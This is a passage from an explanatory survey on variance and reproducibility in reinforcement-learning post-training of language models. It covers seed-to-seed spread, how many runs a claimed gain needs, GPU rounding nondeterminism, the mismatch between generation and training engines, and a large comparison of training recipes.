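They then trained both methods on two more seeds. The seed presumably changed the order of the problems, the sampled answers and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The table shows two averages of pass@k, one over every number of attempts k up to 64 and one over every k up to 256.

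| Seed | GRPO, up to 64 | Cue-GRPO, up to 64 | Gain | GRPO, up to 256 | Cue-GRPO, up to 256 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30.62 | 32.06 | +1.44 | 39.89 | 42.75 | +2.86 |
| 7 | 30.31 | 30.90 | +0.59 | 37.58 | 39.48 | +1.90 |
| 123 | 30.37 | 29.92 | −0.45 | 38.03 | 38.66 | +0.63 |
| Mean | 30.43 | 30.96 | +0.53 | 38.50 | 40.30 | +1.80 |

The new method does better on two seeds and worse on one with up to 64 attempts, and better on all three with up to 256. Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the benefit is most reliable when the model gets many attempts. Seed 42 gives the largest gain in both cases, and a paper that reported only that seed would have put the gain at 2.86 points instead of 1.80.

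Even the consistent result is uncertain. The three gains of 2.86, 1.90 and 0.63 have a standard deviation of 1.12 and a standard error of 1.12 / √3, or 0.65. With only three values, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, from −1.0 to +4.6. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win all three comparisons about one time in eight.

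A fourth GRPO run in the paper is another hint of how much GRPO's scores can vary. Cao and colleagues trained it for a separate set of experiments, and it scored 32.64 with up to 128 attempts, while the three runs above scored between 33.90 and 34.99 on the same measure. They advise against comparing the two sets of results directly, and the settings may have differed. But the four scores span 2.35 points, more than twice Cue-GRPO's mean gain of 0.99 over GRPO on that measure.

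The 4.4-point gain at pass@256, a net four problems out of 90, also depends on very few answers. Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO never did, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO never did. Cue-GRPO gave only 12 right answers in 2,048 attempts at those eight problems, so testing the same two models again could noticeably change the count.

### How many runs a 2-point gain needs

The formula from the Atari section gives the number of runs per method as about 15.7 × (σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain to detect. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 98 runs of each method if the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 4 if it is 1 point.

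| Repeated training | Standard deviation | Runs per method for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B model | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Raoof and colleagues, main benchmarks | 0.8 | 3 |
| Cao and colleagues, GRPO with up to 256 attempts | 1.2 | 6 |
| Cao and colleagues, Cue-GRPO with up to 256 attempts | 2.2 | 19 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 | 76 |

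The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when its answer is small. Simulations by Colas's team suggest that five or six runs would be safer than four.

The estimate of about 100 runs quoted earlier, from Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, uses the 5-point figure. Verma argues that authors should attach such a "variance budget" to every gain they claim. The 5 points are approximate, and Verma warns that such a number must be the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the sampling error of a finite test.

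None of the studies in the table measured a standard deviation as high as 5, so it is better to treat 98 runs as a cautious example than as a general requirement. Verma's experiments also show how much the standard deviation depends on the setup. In one comparison, storing weights in a 4-bit format cut it to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7.

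Verma's advice is inconsistent for larger gains. One table's caption calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but the table itself rates that case only "suggestive" and requires 16 seeds. The table is right, because with a standard deviation of 5 and three runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, nearly as large as the gain.

The difference between a σ of 1 and a σ of 5 determines whether an experiment is feasible. One run of Zheng's 32-billion-parameter model took about 11,300 GPU-hours. Comparing two methods would take about 113,000 GPU-hours if σ is 1 (five runs each) and about 2.2 million if σ is 5 (98 runs each).

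### What a shared starting model changes

The results with correct rewards fit the earlier guess that training runs starting from the same capable model would vary less than runs of agents trained on control tasks. The standard deviation was 0.5 to 2 points, a small spread compared with that of the PPO pendulum runs, about 30 percent of which scored near zero.

There are good reasons to expect runs that start from the same pretrained model to vary less. The model already solves some problems in the first batch, so it doesn't depend on a lucky discovery to earn any reward. Problems that the starting model always or never solves are also likely to have the same outcome in every run. And training often changes the model only slightly. Zheng's team used a learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one more than a thousand times higher, though learning rates for LoRA and full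 training aren't directly comparable.

But the starting weights can't be the whole explanation. The *PolyPythias* models began from different random weights, yet their accuracy was mostly stable. The image classifiers that Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 times also had mostly stable accuracy. In both cases the model learned from a fixed dataset, not from data it produced itself.

Runs with the same starting model can also end with very different results. When Mao's team trained one OLMo model on random rewards, a single run out of 16 accounted for nearly all of the average gain. A shared starting model may keep results similar mainly when the reward pushes every run in the same direction. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would apply the same reinforcement learning many times to one pretrained model and once to each of many models that differ only in their pretraining seed.

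### What three runs can't show

Three runs give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate this interval for their own result and get 2.3 to 27.7 points. For an estimate of 0.5 points, like the one for Zheng's larger model, the interval is about 0.3 to 3.1. If the true standard deviation were 3.1 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 39 runs per method instead of one.

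Zheng's team found small spreads at all three levels of strictness. This is better evidence than any one set of three runs, because extreme values are less plausible when several comparisons agree.

Three runs can also easily miss a rare failure. If one run in five fails, as with the largest *PolyPythias* models, three runs would miss the failure about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three scores about 8 points low, but their estimate comes from one bad run out of three, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1 to 91 percent.

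### The stages before the last one

Each of these post-training comparisons repeats one stage and keeps everything before it fixed. Zheng's runs share a fine-tuned model, and so do Raoof's. The spread within each set of runs therefore doesn't include the variation that would come from repeating the fine-tuning, regenerating its training examples or pretraining another base model.

More runs of the last stage do not reduce that variation. For r reinforcement learning runs from one starting model, the variance of their average score is

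$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average score}) = \sigma_{\text{start}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{RL}}^2}{r}$$

Here σ<sub>start</sub> is the standard deviation from the choice of starting model, and σ<sub>RL</sub> is the standard deviation between reinforcement learning runs. If they are 2 points and 1 point, the total standard deviation is √(4 + 1/3), or 2.08 points, with three runs and 2.00 points with 100 runs. The formula has the same structure as Miller's for test questions.

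The choice of starting model matters less when comparing two methods, because a model that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. It does change the difference if it suits one method better. Raoof's team showed how much the gain from one method can depend on the starting model. On the three benchmarks used during development, reinforcement learning raised the average score of their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from 15.1 to 21.7, but raised that of Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning only from 2.7 to 3.6. These two starting models differ by a whole stage of training, so changing the pretraining seed would presumably matter much less, but nobody can estimate that effect from three runs that start from one model.

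Measuring it requires several pretrained models that differ only by seed. With *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues released such models, including extra versions at 160 million parameters in which only the starting weights or only the data order changed. Models that small can do little of the mathematics or programming used in these experiments. Another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds in 2024. These would be more suitable, but the team had not released them when *PolyPythias* appeared.

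## Rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it

Hardware rounding is the only source of randomness listed earlier that setting a random seed can't control. In reinforcement learning on language models, it can determine whether a training run stays stable or collapses.

### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4.

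- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Starting with the small numbers, 4 + 4 is 8. Then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, although the exact sum is zero.

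A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes. A kernel, the GPU program for one operation such as multiplying two matrices, divides these sums among the GPU's many cores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that the kernels that generate text normally add in a fixed order, and that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. The common explanation for varying outputs, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong.

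The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. With many requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If there are too few requests to keep every core busy, the kernel splits each sum across cores and then adds the partial results. The answer to one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

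The number of GPUs has a similar effect. When several GPUs share a layer of the model, each computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their parts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and the answers differed in every case. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by over 4 percent. That is little more than one question on a 30-question exam, so it doesn't show that any number of GPUs is better than another.

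*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, identifies the GPU model as another cause. It describes how a small rounding difference early in a long answer can lead to a different chain of reasoning. This may partly explain why scores differed across computing clusters in the 2025 mathematics retest.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

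To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Even at a temperature of zero, the model wrote 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The two continuations were presumably almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one ranked first. A fixed seed wouldn't prevent such divergence at higher temperatures, because it fixes the random number used to select a token but not the tokens' probabilities.

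The company fixed this with kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. A smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than the usual kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another common program for generating text, built on this work in the same month.

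These kernels don't help when the number of GPUs changes. Ziyang Zhang and colleagues solved that problem by always adding in pairs. For example, eight partial results (a to h) always combine as ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)). Two GPUs can each compute one half of this expression and four can each compute one pair, so the order of the additions stays the same.

### Deterministic deep Q-learning in 2018

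Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) had studied the same problem in game-playing agents. For *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote a version of deep Q-learning (DQN, the predecessor of Rainbow) and controlled every source of chance in it. Five training runs on the Atari game Breakout then produced identical networks. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

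| What varied | Mean final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 |
| Choice of stored experience to train on | 132.8 | 8.9 |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 |

GPU rounding alone produced a standard deviation of 12 percent of the mean. The rounding differences didn't change any action for tens of thousands of steps, but then the agents began to collect different experience and grew less alike. With only five runs per row, the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

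The 146.7 in the first row is one result repeated five times, and it happens to be higher than the average in every other row. The result repeated exactly only on the same setup, and the same program gave a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU type, operating system and library versions.

### Two programs with the same weights

In reinforcement learning on language models, two programs usually process each answer, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. This additional problem is called the training-inference mismatch. A generation engine such as vLLM writes the answer one token at a time. A training engine then processes the finished answer all at once, recomputes the probability of every token and updates the weights. The probabilities differ because the two engines use different kernels.

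The generation engine assigns probabilities μ to answers, and the training engine assigns probabilities π. The policy gradient is an average over answers drawn from π, but the answers come from μ. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by π/μ. If π gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and μ gives it 0.01, the answer appears half as often as it would under π, so its contribution is doubled.

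For a whole answer y of T tokens, the ratio is a product over the tokens:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\right)$$

Here δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities for one token. A δ of 0.001 means that the probabilities differ by about 0.1 percent.

Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and the two engines' probabilities for each token differ by 0.1 percent. If the training engine's probability is always higher, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000. If the direction of the difference is random, most of the errors cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1, so the ratio is usually within about 10 percent of 1.

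Measured discrepancies are larger than that. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compared vLLM with a standard training engine on 2.9 million tokens written by R1-Distill, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the mathematics retest. The average δ was −0.00065. It is negative because the model more often writes tokens whose probability μ overstates. This average is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a 10,000-token answer, it implies the following:

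1. When discrepancies are small, the KL divergence is about half the average of δ². The typical size of δ is therefore √(2 × 0.00065), or 0.036.
2. The 10,000 values of δ add up to −6.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.036 × √10,000, or 3.6.
3. The ratio for a typical answer is e<sup>−6.5</sup>, or about 0.0015.

The average ratio over all answers must be exactly 1, so a few answers must have enormous ratios. If the sums follow a bell curve, only about 4 percent of answers have a ratio above 1, and these would dominate the update. The calculation is rough because it treats errors on different tokens as independent, but it shows why the exact correction is impractical for long answers.

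A program can also pass the ratio test from the 2022 list of PPO details despite the mismatch, if its training engine computes both the old and the new probabilities for PPO or GRPO. The user may then not notice that another engine generated the answers with different probabilities.

### Training with the mismatch removed

The mismatch is one of several possible causes of a collapsed run, along with a poor learning rate or a faulty reward. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, isolated the mismatch by building a generation engine, VeXact, that matches the training engine bit for bit. Both engines use the same model code, and their kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

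The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice with REINFORCE, changing only the generation engine. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse, since nothing else differed between the two runs. VeXact also stayed stable on three seeds with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ke and colleagues later built a similar zero-mismatch system, and all four of their models trained stably with it but collapsed with the ordinary setup. These experiments used mathematics problems, and nearly all the models came from the Qwen family.

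Zhong and colleagues also tested the two usual sources of GRPO's old probabilities. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and later dropped to almost zero. When they came from vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93.

Taking the old probabilities from vLLM corrects the ratio's denominator, but the update is still based on the training engine's probabilities, and an improvement there may not carry over to the engine that generates the answers. In the first ten steps of another experiment, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their advantage indicated, compared with none when using VeXact.

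Engineers often monitor the divergence between the old and new policies as a warning sign. In the recomputed run, it stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The training engine computed both sets of probabilities, so the divergence couldn't reflect the engine's disagreement with vLLM.

### Sixteen bits divided in two ways

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch mainly to the number format. BF16, the usual choice for language models, and the older FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision.

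| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 66,000 |

BF16's wide range is useful in pretraining, where very small gradients would otherwise round to zero. To prevent this in FP16, the training software multiplies the gradients by a large constant and divides by it again before the update. But FP16's steps between numbers are eight times finer than BF16's, and Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

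One experiment compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 mathematics problems that R1-Distill solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy close to 100 percent. With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73 percent in one training framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. With FP16 for both generation and training, accuracy reached 99 percent.

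The untrained model scored about the same in either format, so FP16 didn't simply make it better at mathematics. Training in BF16 and generating the answers in 32-bit precision also gave a stable run, but generation took nearly three times as long.

Once the team switched to FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. An algorithm that beats another in a published BF16 comparison may therefore only be better at tolerating rounding errors, and its advantage could vanish on a system with less mismatch.

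A more limited change is for both engines to use 32-bit precision only in the last layer, which produces the token probabilities. Khatri and colleagues tested this in their large comparison of training recipes. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the success rate it would approach with unlimited compute, and the change raised this estimate from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of their final recipe suggest an error margin of about 0.02, so the gain is probably real.

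The 32-bit layer made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model once their other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only a few of its many subnetworks to process each token, and a small rounding difference can change which ones. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 32-bit last layer did not prevent collapse.

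### Truncating and masking the ratios

Importance sampling corrects the update without changing either engine. Because the exact ratios vary so much, practical versions set a limit. If the limit is 3 and an answer or token has a ratio of 5, truncation gives it a weight of 3, while masking drops it from the update. Both reduce the influence of extreme ratios but make the gradient slightly wrong on average.

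The correction worked in a test by Thinking Machines Lab. An uncorrected run collapsed partway through, while one with importance weights trained smoothly, as did a third run with bitwise-identical engines. Other experiments disagree about which version works:

- Qi and colleagues found that truncating token by token only delayed the collapse. Masking whole answers kept BF16 training stable, but progress was slow and accuracy stopped at 95 percent.
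- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that truncating token by token was the only correction that prevented a collapse. Most of the others led to a worse collapse than no correction at all.
- Zhong and colleagues came close to VeXact's results by truncating individual tokens and also rejecting whole answers with a large total mismatch.

The experiments used different models, training problems and limits, so all three results could be correct for their own setups. Most of the training curves also seem to come from single runs, so chance is hard to rule out.

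Importance sampling has two further drawbacks. First, GRPO versions of it need the training engine to process every answer one extra time, which adds about a third to the training computation if the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Qi and colleagues give 25 percent, which is the extra pass's share of the new total. Second, the correction improves the model as the training engine computes it, but users get answers from a generation engine. Making the two engines identical removes this gap, and reducing their mismatch narrows it.

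### The argument for a lower learning rate

In February 2026, Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues argued that the mismatch is more a problem of optimization than of precision. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch grew sharply. That growth suggests that rounding is not just constant background noise. When they cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have more effect.

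Their run collapsed with FP16 much as it had with BF16. This contradicts Qi and colleagues' claim that FP16 virtually eliminates the problem. Qi's team also had better results with FP16 on larger Qwen3 base models, so the choice of base model doesn't obviously explain the disagreement.

The mathematical argument for a lower learning rate is that an update's expected progress shrinks in proportion to the rate, while the penalty from random noise shrinks with the square of the rate. At a tenth of the rate, training needs ten times as many steps to make the same progress, but each step has a hundredth of the penalty, so the total penalty falls to a tenth.

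This works for random noise but not for errors that consistently point in one direction. The same derivation has a term for such bias, and that term shrinks only as fast as the progress does. Zhong's team found that recomputed probabilities distort the update differently for good and bad answers, which is a bias of this kind.

Keeping the learning rate low throughout would waste time early in training, so the team lowers it only after a warning sign, a sudden increase in answer length. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They also proved that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. Tripling the length therefore raises this limit ninefold, although the actual error may be far below it.

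Their rule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval, about 1.8 times the number of steps before answers lengthen, down to a minimum of a tenth of the original rate. On the 4-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened at step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. On an 8-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened at step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from just these two models, so other models may need a different one.

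Lowering the learning rate clearly helps, but the original rate may not be the root cause. Ke and colleagues built a system with zero mismatch, and it trained Qwen3 models of the same two sizes stably at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, though on different problems. The simplest explanation for both results is that the mismatch starts the damage and a high learning rate lets it grow.

### Where the rounding happens

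In October 2026, Ke and colleagues stopped the collapse without removing most of the mismatch. They began with compilation, an option that merges several operations into one kernel. A merged kernel can keep an intermediate result in 32 bits, while separate kernels round it to 16 bits before passing it on.

Two programs that both store three-digit results can get different answers when they multiply 1.004 by 300, because they round at different points. A program that rounds 1.004 to 1.00 before multiplying gets 300. A program that multiplies first gets 301.2, which it rounds to 301.

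The team trained R1-Distill in BF16 with compilation on or off in each engine. Training was stable when both engines compiled or neither did, and it collapsed when only one did. When the training engine did not compile, turning compilation off in vLLM was enough to stabilize training, even though this did not increase numerical precision.

They then left vLLM unchanged and made the training engine round where vLLM does in three parts of the network. This prevented the collapse in all four Qwen-family models. Changing only one of these parts, the calculation that encodes each token's position, was also enough and added just 1 to 2 percent to the training computation.

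This fix barely changed the average mismatch. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the KL divergence per token by 3.4 percent, from 0.00074 to 0.00072. Over 10,000 tokens, the average sum of the δ values would move only from −7.4 to −7.2, so the ratios would be almost as extreme as before. The size of the mismatch therefore can't be the only thing that matters. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network affect the updates more than errors elsewhere, but they haven't shown why the position calculation is so important.

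vLLM compiles by default, and the standard training engine in these experiments does not. A paper could report its seed, its number format and every GRPO hyperparameter without mentioning compilation, and a reader who changed that one setting could see a stable run collapse.

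## A 400,000 GPU-hour comparison of training recipes

To find out whether a setting such as compilation or numerical precision matters, a team has to retrain the same model with only that setting changed. Khatri and colleagues did this for about a dozen settings in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and used them to measure the model's success rate every 100 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. They first changed one choice at a time in a baseline resembling GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

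### A curve with a ceiling

A method that learns quickly may also level off early, so its score partway through training can mislead. Khatri's team therefore fitted a curve to each run, which is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate and R<sub>C</sub> is the rate after C GPU-hours. A is the success rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

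Two hypothetical methods both start at 30 percent. Method X has a ceiling of 50 percent, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. Method Y has a ceiling of 60 percent, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. After 4,000 GPU-hours, X has made 1 / (1 + (1,000/4,000)²), or 94 percent, of its 20-point gain and is at 48.8 percent. Y has made half of its 30-point gain and is at 45.0 percent.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
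|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 2,000 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| 4,000 | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| 8,000 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| 16,000 | 49.9 | 54.0 |
| 64,000 | 50.0 | 58.2 |

The curves cross at about 7,600 GPU-hours, so a team that trains for 4,000 GPU-hours would recommend X and a team that trains for 16,000 would recommend Y. Each would be right for the amount of compute it used, and running more seeds would only make both teams more confident in their recommendations.

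### Which choices moved the ceiling

In the first round, the two changes that raised the fitted ceiling most were the 32-bit last layer and a different loss function, CISPO. It replaced the loss of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. DAPO's loss drops a token from the update once its probability has moved past the limit, while CISPO keeps the token but caps its weight. A third loss, GSPO, computes a single probability ratio for the whole answer and did nearly as well as CISPO.

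Three ways of normalizing advantages performed about equally. Letting some GPUs keep generating answers while others updated the weights mainly made training faster.

The fitted values for the longer ScaleRL runs show larger effects from the scale of training:

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
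| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| 8 answers per problem instead of 16 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 32 answers per problem | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

The larger batch behaves like Method Y. If these values are right and both runs start from the same success rate, up to 40 percent, the smaller batch stays ahead until between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. Few groups could train long enough to see the larger batch overtake it.

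Khatri and colleagues classify some choices inconsistently. In the abstract, they list the choice of training problems among those that mainly affect speed, but in the first round, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling. They also put the method of overlapping generation and training in the speed group there, but in an appendix they describe it as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling.

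In the second round, the team reversed one ScaleRL choice at a time, and all the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of each other. Going back to DAPO's loss, which had looked much worse in the first round, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed A. The 32-bit layer also mattered much less in the full recipe than it had in the first round. The team kept ScaleRL's loss and the 32-bit layer anyway, arguing that a component that looks redundant in the full recipe can still add stability or efficiency in other settings. Some of the first-round ceiling estimates may be inaccurate, since the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Even accurate estimates would only show how a choice affects the ceiling within a particular recipe.

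Some losses also need more careful tuning of the clipping limit than others. With DAPO's loss, raising the upper limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it, so longer training can't make up for a poor value. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. GSPO did poorly with limits of the size its own paper recommends and well with limits about ten times larger. Small changes to those larger limits made little difference, but several GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier saved model rescued the 8-billion-parameter runs but not the larger model, and the team found no bug that would explain the collapses.

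ScaleRL also reached a higher ceiling than the team's approximations of four published recipes. For DAPO, for example, the team started with a larger batch instead of refilling batches, because refilling was slow in their codebase. They had also developed ScaleRL on this model and dataset, so the comparison has the unequal tuning problem described earlier.

### The forecast for the longest run

The 100,000 GPU-hour run used a batch size of 2,048. Khatri's team fitted the curve to its first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 0.645. Measurements from the second half stayed close to the extrapolated curve, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which fell to 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours.

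The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted values, the model had achieved 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. The second half could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate.

The short runs of the first round are a harder test. ScaleRL's curve reaches only 70 percent of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours. Excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a run of that length provides roughly 17 measurements to estimate three unknown numbers.

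The error margin of 0.02 for A comes from three ScaleRL runs whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. If the three values were evenly spread over that range, their standard deviation would be 0.015, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.015, or 0.021.

By this estimate, the first-round gain of 0.09 from the 32-bit layer is about four standard deviations. The gains of 0.035 each from larger batches and longer answers are only 1.7 standard deviations. Scores on other mathematics tests also favored both changes, but they came from the same runs and so reflect the same random variation.

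A margin of 0.02 is too small for comparing single runs. Under that margin, the drop from 0.610 to 0.585 with eight answers per problem would count as a real effect, yet the paper describes the curves for different numbers of answers as essentially unchanged. That description is more convincing than treating the drop as real. *IsoCompute Playbook*, which studies how to divide a fixed amount of compute, however, finds that the best number of answers per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed and expected clearer differences with much larger batches, so the two results may be compatible.

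The margin also applies to a stable recipe trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Short runs of the less stable baseline probably vary more, and three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

### Conflicting advice in one codebase

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a related question at a much smaller scale. Published recipes contradicted each other. For example, GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, while Dr. GRPO drops the division to avoid a bias. The team suspected that differences in models, data and settings caused the contradictions. Shengyi Huang, a co-author, had worked on both lists of PPO details.

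The team tested each piece of advice in one framework, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they used a base model and an "aligned" version that had already been post-trained. The training sets had 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems.

| Choice | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Little difference on hard problems |
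| Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 | Aligned models | Base models, which sometimes got worse |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | Base 8B model | Aligned 8B model, which usually did better with averaging within each answer first |
| Ignoring answers that hit the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Little benefit at 20,000 tokens |

Simple arithmetic explains the first row. If half of the answers in a batch are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. On easy problems, the model may soon get 98 percent right. The standard deviation is then √(0.98 × 0.02), or about 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about seven. The updates become too large and training becomes unstable.

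Khatri and colleagues found that normalization made little difference, which agrees with the result on hard problems. ScaleRL also drops problems that have become too easy, so the conditions in which division does harm should rarely arise.

The best clipping limit also depended on model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value tried, while the 8-billion-parameter one did best at 0.28. Liu and colleagues call the first pattern a possible "scaling law", though a trend in one model over a narrow range is weak evidence for one.

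Their results for aligned models need particular caution. Reinforcement learning improved these models by only about 2 percent, so any difference between two clipping limits or averaging rules must be small. Repeated training of other language models gave standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 points in most cases. The shaded bands around the learning curves show how much a curve fluctuates during training, not how much it differs between seeds. The results for easy data are more believable because the team also measured the shrinking standard deviation that would cause the problem.

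For base models, the team recommends just two techniques. The first takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The second averages the loss over all tokens. A plain PPO loss with these two techniques outperformed both GRPO and DAPO in their tests. All of these models belong to the Qwen family, where even random rewards have raised mathematics scores.

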